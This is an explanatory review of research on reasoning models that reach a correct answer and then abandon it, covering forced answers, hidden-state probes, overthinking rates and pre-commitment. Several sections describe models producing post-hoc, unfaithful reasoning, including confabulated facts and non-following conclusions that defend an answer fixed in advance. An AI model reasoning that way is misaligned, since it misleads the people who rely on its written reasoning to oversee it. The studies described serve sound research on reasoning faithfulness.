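# When Longer Reasoning Loses Correct Answers That a Language Model Already Represents

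## Latent answers, stated answers and how each is measured

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Many models answer better when they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems, when it had to answer at once and 84.6% when it reasoned first. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when an attempt succeeds.

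Sometimes, though, a model passes through the right answer and ends on a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, describe a model that faced the question of what would decrease if gulls disappeared. When the researchers cut its reasoning short, it answered krill, which is correct. When it reasoned to the end, it answered herring, although its own explanation had herring increasing. In another case a model had correctly counted six bricks in a picture, then wrote that two were missing on the right side, which was false, and finished with five. In a third, a correct angle of 65° turned into 61° after the model wrote that 2x = 23° and therefore x = 61°. (Half of 23° is 11.5°, so the slip was not a subtle one.)

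The stated answer is easy to find because it appears in the model's output. Researchers measure latent answers, which are harder to establish, either by interrupting the model partway through its reasoning and making it answer, or by reading the answer that its internal activations already represent.

### From one token to the next

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then adjusts. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, often at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this randomness, two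 runs on the same question can end differently, so a comparison of early and final answers should take both from the same run.

Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from the hidden states of earlier tokens into the current token's. This is why written reasoning matters to the answer. The model has the same number of layers for every token, even a hard one, but it can write down an intermediate result that every later token can use. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models use about as many layers as the ordinary models they were developed from, and attributes their improvement to longer text rather than deeper computation per token.

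A mistake in the text affects later tokens in the same way. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) took two-option questions that five fairly small models had answered correctly. They replaced the chain of thought with one containing a planted mistake that pointed to the opposite answer. On a task of spotting anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Replacing the chain with a row of dots changed at most a fifth of the answers on that task. The models therefore often followed incorrect reasoning on questions they could mostly answer correctly without any.

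### Stopping the model and making it answer

A forced answer is the answer a model gives when someone cuts off or skips its reasoning and makes it answer at once. Caldarella and colleagues let a model write its full chain of thought, then split the chain into steps at the line breaks. They cut the chain off after each step and added a sentence in the model's voice ("Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem") and the opening of an answer box, which the model then filled in. They also forced an answer with no reasoning at all. A separate small model extracted the answer from each output, since reasoning models often don't follow the format a benchmark requires.

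In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) test multiple-choice questions by closing the reasoning section early, beginning the answer line, and recording the probability the model assigns to each letter from A to D. This gives both an answer and a degree of confidence.

A run contains a correct-to-wrong change if a forced answer was right at some point and the final stated answer is wrong, as in the krill case. The term also covers runs in which the earlier correct answer came from a probe, described below. Forced answers are concrete and easy to score, but the interruption puts the model in a situation it rarely meets, and the model has to compute something new to respond. The wording of the interruption also has some effect. When Caldarella and colleagues rephrased their added sentence, their estimates of how early each question became solvable shifted more than when they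 only changed the random seed, though the estimates still agreed well. Boppana and colleagues found that in two mid-sized models, forced answers matched the eventual answer less often in the second half of the reasoning than in the first. They suspect that the interrupted model relies too heavily on the calculation it was in the middle of.

### Reading an answer with a probe

The other method leaves the run alone. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a hidden state by a weighted sum. To build one for yes-or-no questions, researchers run the model on many questions and save its hidden state $h$ at a fixed place, for instance at the last token before the reasoning starts. They label each saved state 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then they search for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

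$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for the states with label 1 and near 0 for the rest. There is one weight for each number in the hidden state. For a question with four options the probe has four sets of weights, and the option with the highest score wins. The answer that a probe reads in this way is the latent answer at that moment.

Cox and colleagues used an even simpler method. They averaged the hidden states from questions whose final answer was "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a new hidden state scores high if it points the same way.

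A probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples can memorise those examples, so it has to be scored on questions held out from training. Cox and colleagues trained on 500 questions and tested on another 500. A study that takes many hidden states from each chain of thought also has to split its data by question, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does. States from one chain closely resemble each other, so a random split would put near-copies of the test items in the training data.

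Many studies report the result as AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two positive cases get scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three negative cases get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The probe orders five of the six positive-negative pairs correctly (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

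Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicted whether a model's upcoming answer would be correct. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so always predicting "correct" would have been 89% accurate. That rule would have had an AUROC of 0.5, compared with 0.758 for the probe.

A linear probe looks at one token. That suffices if researchers know where to look, and Cox and colleagues got AUROCs above 0.9 on most of their tasks from the single token before the reasoning. Inside a long chain of thought the relevant token could be anywhere. An attention probe handles this by learning which tokens of a passage to weight, after which it reads the information from their combined hidden states. In its simplest form it has two learned lists of numbers, $q$ and $v$, and computes

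$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}},$$

where $a_t$ is the share of weight that token $t$ receives. Boppana and colleagues compared the two kinds on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with four-option questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU and readings at every point of the text. The attention probe picked out the model's final answer 87.98% of the time and the linear probe 31.85%. An attention probe that they trained on random labels got 28.24%, close to chance, which suggests that the successful one was reading the answer and had not learned to solve the questions itself.

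A probe tests whether information is present in the hidden states, but not whether the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. One way to test for use is steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Where the hidden states are read also matters, because a readout may reflect only the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) found this in some settings in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*.

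### The labels decide what a probe reads

The labels 1 and 0 in the formula can stand for different things. Researchers may label a hidden state with the true answer to the question, the answer the model will give, or whether the model's answer is an error. Published results on "what the model knows" mix all three.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, probed the same hidden states for the model's answer, the true answer and whether the model was wrong. They gave the small model Gemma 2 2B 800 sums of two three-digit numbers, chosen so that it was right on about half, and took the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. Probes for the first digit of the model's own answer reached about 92% accuracy, and probes for the first digit of the true sum also passed 90%. A probe that merely copied the model's digit would have found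 the true digit only about half the time. Probes for error were right more than 90% of the time.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves by probing an early layer, where the two numbers to be added could already be decoded almost perfectly. The true sum could not be decoded there, only in deep layers, so the probes do not seem to be adding. The researchers conclude only that the hidden states probably contain partial and noisy information about the sum, which the probe cleans up.

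Only a probe trained to predict the true answer gives direct evidence about whether a model represents the correct answer. Cox and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict the answer the model will give. If the model is going to say herring, a perfect probe of this kind predicts herring from the start, and training penalizes an early prediction of krill even if krill is correct. Such probes are useful for finding when a model settles on its answer, but they don't show whether it represented a better one.

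Another limitation of a probe for error is that a model can represent that an answer is wrong, or merely uncertain, without representing the right one, as Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) observe in *Inside-Out*. In the addition task, a reliable signal that the first digit is not 7 doesn't identify which of the other digits is correct.

The gap between latent and stated answers varies considerably across tasks. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained two probes on the hidden state just before a direct answer, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 7B chose correctly 58.8% of the time, and the probe for the correct option was 21.3 percentage points more accurate. On the science questions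 of ARC-Challenge, that probe picked the same option as the model 98.5% of the time and was no more accurate. These models wrote no chain of thought, so latent and stated answers can differ before any written reasoning.

### Four combinations

Each question falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the probe's answer is correct and whether the model's stated answer is correct. The numbers below are invented and describe 1,000 questions, with the latent answer probed just before the reasoning begins.

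| | Stated answer right | Stated answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Latent answer right** | 620 (kept) | 60 (lost) |
| **Latent answer wrong** | 180 (gained) | 140 (wrong throughout) |

The probe is right on 620 + 60 = 680 questions, or 68%. The model's stated answers are right on 620 + 180 = 800, or 80%. These totals show that reasoning added 12 points overall, but not that 60 of the 680 right answers the probe could read at the start, nearly 9%, were lost by the end. If the model had kept them and still made its 180 gains, it would have scored 86%.

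The two accuracy figures show only the difference between gains and losses. They would be the same if reasoning had corrected 120 wrong answers and lost no correct ones, or if it had corrected 320 and lost 200. An overall improvement is therefore not evidence that losses are rare, and a study has to track individual questions to find losses.

Caldarella and colleagues report this pattern in the reasoning model Qwen3, which scored 37.0% without reasoning and 55.8% with it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On 22.1% of the questions, the final answer was wrong even though at least one earlier forced answer was right. This criterion is looser than the one in the table because one correct forced answer anywhere in the chain was enough. The average chain had about 125 steps, so some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses.

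Chance could also explain much of the result in the invented example. If the questions have four options, a probe that picked at random would be right on about 50 of the 200 questions that the model got wrong, which is close to the 60 in the example.

The cell with 180 gains also needs careful interpretation, because a wrong latent answer describes the hidden state at only one moment. The model may still have the fact in its weights. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B failed when asked directly. For 59.3% of them, at least one of sixteen chain-of-thought attempts produced the right answer.

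### Overwriting and unused knowledge

The 60 answers could have been lost in two different ways, which cannot be distinguished from the table because it contains only one reading of the hidden states. Distinguishing them requires a second reading, taken when the model states its wrong answer.

If the correct answer can still be read from a model's hidden states when the model gives a wrong one, the model has knowledge it isn't using. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses that shares its name with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The researchers then fed the model the question with each candidate answer and used a linear probe to score the hidden states for correctness. "Volvo Buses" scored highest at 0.465, followed by "Volvo"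 at 0.080, with every BMW answer below them. The probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs tested, while the model's output probabilities did so in three. The model used no chain of thought, so reasoning could not have erased the correct answer. However, the probe was given the right answer to score, and picking out an answer is easier than producing one.

Mehrafarin and colleagues looked for latent correct answers in chains of thought that had ended wrong. They copied the hidden state of a single token from the chain into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They tried every token at every second layer, which for a chain of 150 tokens comes to more than two thousand transplants per problem. For almost every problem, at least one transplant led to the correct answer, but one success among so many attempts is weak evidence. When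 they repeated the successful transplants with random numbers of the same overall size, about a fifth still worked. Successful transplants were also much rarer in chains that had ended wrong than in chains that had ended correctly. The results suggest that many failed chains contain a hidden state that can lead the model to the correct answer, but they are far from showing that the model steadily represents that answer and ignores it.

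The other possibility is overwriting, in which the reasoning causes the correct-to-wrong change and the correct answer can no longer be read from the hidden states afterwards. Both parts are hard to establish. To show that the reasoning caused the change, researchers have to alter or remove the suspect steps and see whether the correct answer survives. To show that the correct answer was lost, they have to rely on a probe finding nothing, and Han and colleagues warn that a probe can also find nothing because it trained badly.

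The krill case is unresolved under these definitions. The forced answer shows that the model would have said krill at one point, and it later said herring, but nobody read its hidden states at the end. Its text still contained the statement that herring would increase, so the model may have had knowledge it did not use.

An answer that is still in the hidden states could in principle be retrieved after the model has finished, but one that has been overwritten could only have been preserved by stopping earlier or changing the reasoning.

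### Three views of what the reasoning does

On the first view, the model reaches the right answer, and later steps in its own reasoning text then displace it. If so, stopping the reasoning at the right moment should recover many correct answers, and the correct answer should fade from the hidden states as the wrong one replaces it.

On the second view, the model commits to an answer before the chain of thought begins (pre-commitment) and then generates reasoning that supports it. If so, a probe at the last token before the reasoning should predict the stated answer, whether right or wrong, and few answers should change during the reasoning.

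The third view is that writing out its reasoning lets the model reach facts and results that it could not have produced immediately. If so, gains should far outnumber losses, and many of the apparent losses should be early guesses that happened to be right.

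## The view that reasoning displaces correct answers

On this view, nothing in a chain of thought marks an answer as finished, so a model that has already reached the right answer can try a second method, make a mistake and carry it through to the end. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances both to find the right answer and to lose it, so accuracy need not rise with length. Researchers call reasoning for longer than necessary "overthinking".

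Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, made models stop reasoning at different lengths and described three stages. In the first, the model reasons very little, and its final responses are short and often wrong. In the second, it makes up for missing reasoning by working through the problem in its final response, and accuracy climbs. In the third, accuracy levels off and the model mostly re-checks its work. They call the start of the third stage the reasoning completion point and argue that text after it adds little and can lead to loops or mistaken corrections. They detected this point from how highly the model ranked the token that ends its reasoning. Stopping there cut token use by more than 30% on average, while accuracy held or rose slightly. Because accuracy stays high in the third stage, this is mainly evidence that the extra text is unnecessary. To find out how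 often it also does harm, researchers need to know what the model would have answered at earlier points in its reasoning.

### From the first correct answer to the last

Caldarella and colleagues use the forced answers described earlier to find the shortest prefix of a chain after which the model answers correctly. A prefix is the part of the chain up to a given step, and it may contain no steps. They then compare the answer from that prefix with the answer from the complete chain.

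If both are right, the steps in between are verbose overthinking, which wastes computation but does no harm. If the complete chain gives a wrong answer, the case is harmful overthinking. Write $z_i = 1$ if the forced answer after step $i$ is right and $z_i = 0$ if it is wrong, let $N$ be the number of steps, and let $\tau$ be the first $i$ with $z_i = 1$ (infinite if there is none). The harmful rate over a set of questions $D$ is

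$$H = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\tau(x) < \infty \text{ and } z_N(x) = 0\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a six-step chain gives wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, starting from the answer without reasoning. Then $\tau = 2$ and $z_6 = 0$, so the chain counts as harmful. Had the last answer been right, the chain would count as verbose, even though it went wrong for a while at step 4.

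The researchers also report an "optimal" accuracy, calculated by stopping every chain at its first correct prefix. By definition, this equals the ordinary accuracy plus the harmful rate, $H$. The 23.3-point improvement they report for the model R1-VL on MathVision, a set of mathematics questions with pictures, is therefore equal to $H$. Nobody could obtain this improvement in practice without an answer key.

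The table shows some of their results as percentages. GPQA and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) use only text. AI2D contains questions about diagrams, and MMStar contains questions about pictures more generally.

| Model | Questions | Right without reasoning | Right after full reasoning | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
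| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 20.3 |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 33.3 |
| VL-Rethinker | AI2D | 82.4 | 83.6 | 7.1 |
| VL-Rethinker | MMStar | 62.7 | 63.0 | 13.7 |
| DualMind-VLM | AI2D | 82.9 | 83.3 | 3.9 |
| DualMind-VLM | MMStar | 62.3 | 64.4 | 7.1 |

Full reasoning beats no reasoning in every row, but on the picture questions the gains are small, and the harmful rate is higher than any of those gains. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its rates are rough estimates. The first correct answer tended to come early. Qwen3 wrote an average of 372.5 steps per AIME problem, and stopping at the first correct prefix would have cut that to 29.9.

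Caldarella and colleagues address the concern about lucky guesses by comparing answer formats. Among picture questions that a model got right at some point, the harmful share was 0.11 for multiple choice and 0.24 for free-form answers, where a lucky guess is much less likely. This is reasonable evidence that chance is not the whole explanation. However, the two formats use different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

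The researchers used another model, Qwen3.6-35B, to classify the main error in each of 4,842 harmful chains from the picture benchmarks. They gave it the last prefix with a right answer and the complete chain, and asked for the main error between the two. Calculation errors were not the most common kind for any pairing of model and benchmark, and never made up much more than a fifth of the errors. Misreadings of the picture reached 73.8% for ThinkLite-VL on MathVision, and logical errors reached 70.9% for R1-VL on MathVerse, another set of mathematics questions with diagrams. The logical category is broad because it includes any change of answer that no new evidence supports, and the judging model had to choose a category even in ambiguous cases. Still, calculation slips like the one that turned 65° into 61° seem to be the exception.

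Stopping chains early lowered accuracy in tests by Caldarella and colleagues, which suggests that length alone does not cause the harm. They stopped each chain once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Waiting for five steps cut the average chain from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for two cut the average to 5.1 steps and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. The rule can stop a model that has settled on a wrong answer before it recovers.

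They also report that the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4% and 14.1%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the definition. Accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of questions with a right answer anywhere in the chain. Cutting a chain short can't raise that share, yet the sum rises from 76.6% to 82.7% under the five-step rule. The drop in accuracy is the more reliable result. DualMind-VLM, which is trained to choose between short and long reasoning, did somewhat better than VL-Rethinker. It wrote half as many steps with nearly the same accuracy, and its harmful rate was 8.6%, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker.

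### Giving the model more tokens

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, varied the length of reasoning directly. They gave two models of 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" so that it continued. When it reached the budget, they closed its reasoning and made it answer. On 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 they report these accuracies, in percent:

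| Budget in tokens | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 28.2 | 37.8 | 46.5 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| s1-32B | 24.8 | 33.2 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 45.8 |

On GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions, the R1 model peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000. In all three cases, accuracy rose far more before the peak than it fell afterward.

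The AIME figures also don't fit the study's setup. The researchers set the models to give the same output every time, so with 60 problems accuracy can only move in steps of 1.67 points. Neither 55.8% nor 54.9% matches a whole number of problems, and the drop between them is about half a problem. The counts of changed answers are inconsistent too. Each count is described as covering all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so it should shrink as the starting budget rises, but the correct-to-wrong count grows from 31 to 83. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the late decline on AIME is weak evidence.

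*Does Thinking More Always Help?* also reports that accuracy first rises and then declines when researchers extend the reasoning with prompts such as "Wait". Its explanation is that extra thinking makes the output more variable. If so, some of the decline would come from answers varying more widely rather than from the model considering the right answer and rejecting it.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues looked for such rejections by reading 80 randomly chosen cases in which the R1 model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on AIME. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered its correct answer and abandoned it. In 16, it tried a different method and made an error carrying it out. In the other 10, the text became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason.

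These 54 cases are the study's most direct support for the view that the written reasoning itself leads the model away from correct answers. The sample contains no cases in which a model reconsidered a wrong answer and corrected it, so it can't show whether reconsidering is harmful overall. The added "Wait" may also have prompted some of the reconsidering. As a check, the researchers ran the R1 model without it and found 71.9% accuracy for chains under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% for chains over 12,000. But models write more on harder problems, so that comparison can't separate the effects of length and difficulty.

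Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, search the model's unaltered chain for stated answers, such as "the answer is X". They call it answer drift when one of these answers is right but the last one is wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning penalizes every token of a failed attempt equally, including the tokens that led to a right answer. Their training method instead rewards the stretches that lead to a right answer and penalizes those that lead to a wrong one. Added to a strong baseline, it raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 58.13% to 59.45%, although accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. If displaced answers were a major cause of failure on these benchmarks, training against them might have raised accuracy more.

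In the two worked examples, the untrained model failed to give a final answer rather than replacing the right answer with a wrong one. On two AIME 2025 problems, it wrote the right answers, 279 and 237, more than once but kept checking until it ran out of tokens.

### Losses against repairs

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, counted the corrections as well as the losses. They cut each chain at every tenth of its length, closed the reasoning to force an answer and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They call this probing, although they trained no classifier on hidden states. They tested three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions with up to ten options.

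The researchers counted losses by comparing each model's answer without reasoning to its answer after the full chain. Depending on the model, 7% to 11% of questions went from right to wrong on GPQA Diamond, and 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy still rose by 18 to 31 points on GPQA Diamond and 18 to 33 on MMLU-Pro. Adding the losses to these gains shows that between 25% and 42% of questions went from wrong to right on GPQA Diamond, and between 22% and 38% on MMLU-Pro. For each answer lost, the models corrected at least two and a half on GPQA Diamond and more than four on MMLU-Pro.

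Some of those losses came from formatting rather than bad reasoning. Qwen3-8B put LaTeX answer-box formatting into about 27% of its chains, and its forced answers after those chains were heavily biased towards option A. On MMLU-Pro, it was right 33.6% of the time after chains with this formatting and 71.6% of the time after the others. The formatting explains at least part of the drop in its accuracy between the 90% cut and the end, which looks just like overthinking.

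The study's control experiments support the mechanism behind the view. When Ballon and colleagues replaced a reasoning chain with random tokens of the same length, accuracy stayed close to its level without reasoning. When they used a chain written for a different question, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell 6 to 18 points below that level. Misleading text can therefore make a model lose answers that it would have given without the text. This evidence is causal, but the model would not have written that text for the question it was answering.

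They also gave a second, usually stronger model unfinished chains of reasoning that had led the first model to a wrong answer. When the second model saw the first 80% of such a chain on GPQA Diamond and had to answer at once, it repeated the same wrong answer 50% to 66% of the time. When it could continue reasoning first, it repeated the answer 30% to 57% of the time. Some of these repeats must be errors the second model would have made anyway, since another model had already got the same questions wrong. But the improvement with further reasoning counts against the view that more text mainly does damage.

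### How much does continuing cost?

The harmful rate of 22.1% for Qwen3 on GPQA is two to three times the loss that Ballon and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond. Much of this gap probably comes from how the two studies counted. Ballon and colleagues checked one early answer per question, whereas Caldarella and colleagues checked about 125 and needed only one of them to be right. More frequent checks also detect more brief changes in the forced answers. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found about three changes per chain that reverted within a few steps on multiple-choice and numeric questions.

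One remedy is to force many answers at each point. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) forced 16 answers from each of six models at every point where they cut the reasoning off. On average, the share of correct answers was 9.03 percentage points lower at the end of the reasoning than at the best cutoff point. The gap was 1.83 points on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, 4.88 on AIME, 12.42 on programming tasks and 16.98 on GPQA Diamond.

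These figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best cut after seeing the results. Suppose a chain has 30 cuts and the model's true chance of being right is 50% at every one. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will typically have about 12 right, or 75%, by luck alone. The chain would then seem to lose 25 points even though the model's true accuracy never changed. This inflation is largest when the model is unsure and smallest when it is nearly always right, so it may explain part of the difference between GPQA and MATH.

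Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, avoid this by fixing the starting point before they look at the ending. They ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on MATH-500 and forced an answer every 512 tokens. In each chain that gave a right answer within the first 2,048 tokens, they found the first point where it did so, and from each of these 379 points they generated four new continuations. Stopping at these points would have given the right answer every time, so any error in the new continuations comes from continuing.

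That loss averaged 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. Displacement does happen, but it is concentrated in a few problems, where it happens repeatedly. At the 12 points whose original chains had ended wrong, only 47.9% of the new continuations ended right, compared with 98.0% at the other points. Even a rule that used the correct answers to stop each chain at its best point would have gained only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for a related 7-billion-parameter model. These are small models tested on mathematics, where Guan and colleagues also found small losses, and the result may not carry over to science questions.

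Zhou, Rong and Lin also explain why accuracy curves can fall even when no answer gets worse. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. If two of the correct chains finish, only one of the remaining two is right, and accuracy among unfinished chains drops to 50% although no answer has changed. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but the exclusion of finished chains lowered accuracy by 16.8 points.

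Caldarella and colleagues report that the probability of still being right drops to about 0.2 roughly a hundred steps after the first right answer. The same effect may contribute to this drop, because only very long chains have that many steps left, and those tend to come from the hardest questions. It can't explain the AIME curves of Zhou, Ling and colleagues in the same way, since adding "Wait" kept the model working on every problem.

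### From a changed answer to lost knowledge

All of this evidence consists of answers that models wrote, nearly all of them forced. These studies can show that a model would have been right if stopped earlier. But none of them used a probe to check whether the right answer was still in the hidden states after the stated answer changed, so they can't show whether the right answer was overwritten or was still there but unused.

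An experiment by Zhou, Rong and Lin shows that a forced answer can wrongly suggest that a model has lost the right answer. At 90 points where the small model had a right answer, they inserted a sentence that claimed an earlier error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right only 32.2% of the time and gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it ended right 93.6% of the time, against 94.4% without the inserted sentence. It could still recover the answer, either from its hidden states or from the correct work earlier in the text.

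To show that reasoning destroys knowledge, supporters of the view would first need a probe, trained on true answers, that decodes the right answer before the change reliably enough to rule out a lucky guess. They would then need to find the step responsible, which they could do by sampling new continuations from just before and just after a suspect step. If the first set mostly ends right and the second mostly ends wrong, that step caused the error. Finally, the probe would have to fail at the end of the chain on these questions but still work at the same place in chains that end correctly. Otherwise, the probe might just work poorly that late in the text.

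## The view that the answer is settled before the reasoning begins

A model can lose a correct answer while reasoning only if its answer changes, and on many questions it doesn't seem to. Boppana and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the term "New World Order". Before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning, their probe predicted which option it would choose with more than 90% confidence. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

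On this view, a model has often settled on its answer before it starts to reason. It passes the whole question through all its layers before it writes its first token, which can be enough if the question needs only recall. Cox and colleagues add that settling early might be efficient, because when computation is limited, it is wasteful to rework an answer the model already represents with high confidence. A model that makes a mistake partway through its reasoning may also do better to return to its first answer than to continue from the mistake. Both habits help when the first answer is right, but when it is wrong, they lead the model to defend it fluently. If models usually work this way, reasoning seldom replaces the first answer, and most wrong answers were wrong before the reasoning began.

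### Reading the answer before the first step

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models, which are not trained to reason at length. The four tasks use yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence mixes eras (Anachronisms), whether a statement fits a described order of objects (Logical Deduction), whether an action is appropriate (Social Chemistry), and whether a sentence about sport is plausible (Sports Understanding). For example, a sentence mixes eras if a man at the battle of Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone.

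Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers took the hidden state $h$ at the final colon and computed

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad s = \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}.$$

As before, $w$ is the average hidden state for "yes" minus the average for "no", and the labels are the model's answers after reasoning. The score $s$ runs from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). The table shows the AUROC of this score at the best layer and, in brackets, the change in accuracy in percentage points when the model reasoned instead of answering at once.

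| Model | Anachronisms | Logical Deduction | Social Chemistry | Sports Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.688 (−0.2) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.878 (+24.2) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.707 (+3.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.690 (+10.8) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) |
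| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.778 (+10.2) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) |

On Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly, and reasoning made little difference to average accuracy. The probe did worst on Logical Deduction, where reasoning helped most, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers during the reasoning. Sports Understanding fits this pattern less well, because reasoning helped almost as much there on average, yet the probe could usually predict the answer.

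### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether the models use this direction, Cox and colleagues also steered them. At every token after the prompt, they added $\alpha w$ to the hidden state $h$, where a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They took questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. As a control, they steered with equal strength in a random direction orthogonal to $w$.

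In every case, the push along $w$ flipped more answers than the random push. The random push also flipped answers, but its flip rate levelled off at around half, as expected from a model guessing between two options. The gap was widest in the two largest models, which the random push affected least.

The steered models defended their wrong answers in two main ways. In confabulation, the model invents a fact that supports the answer. One model, asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible and steered towards "yes", wrote that he is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In non-entailment, the model's facts are right but its conclusion doesn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were.

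Most of the data are less clear-cut than these examples, which look like reasoning in the service of a fixed answer. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to classify the chains. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as both. Chains with both faults became more common as the steering grew stronger, which suggests that steering often worked partly by damaging the reasoning. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so some flips may come from a direct effect on the answer, with no earlier commitment involved.

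The method worked much worse on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Its AUROC passed 0.9 only on Anachronisms, and even on that task, steering flipped barely more answers than the random push did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on the text they write because reinforcement learning has made that text useful.

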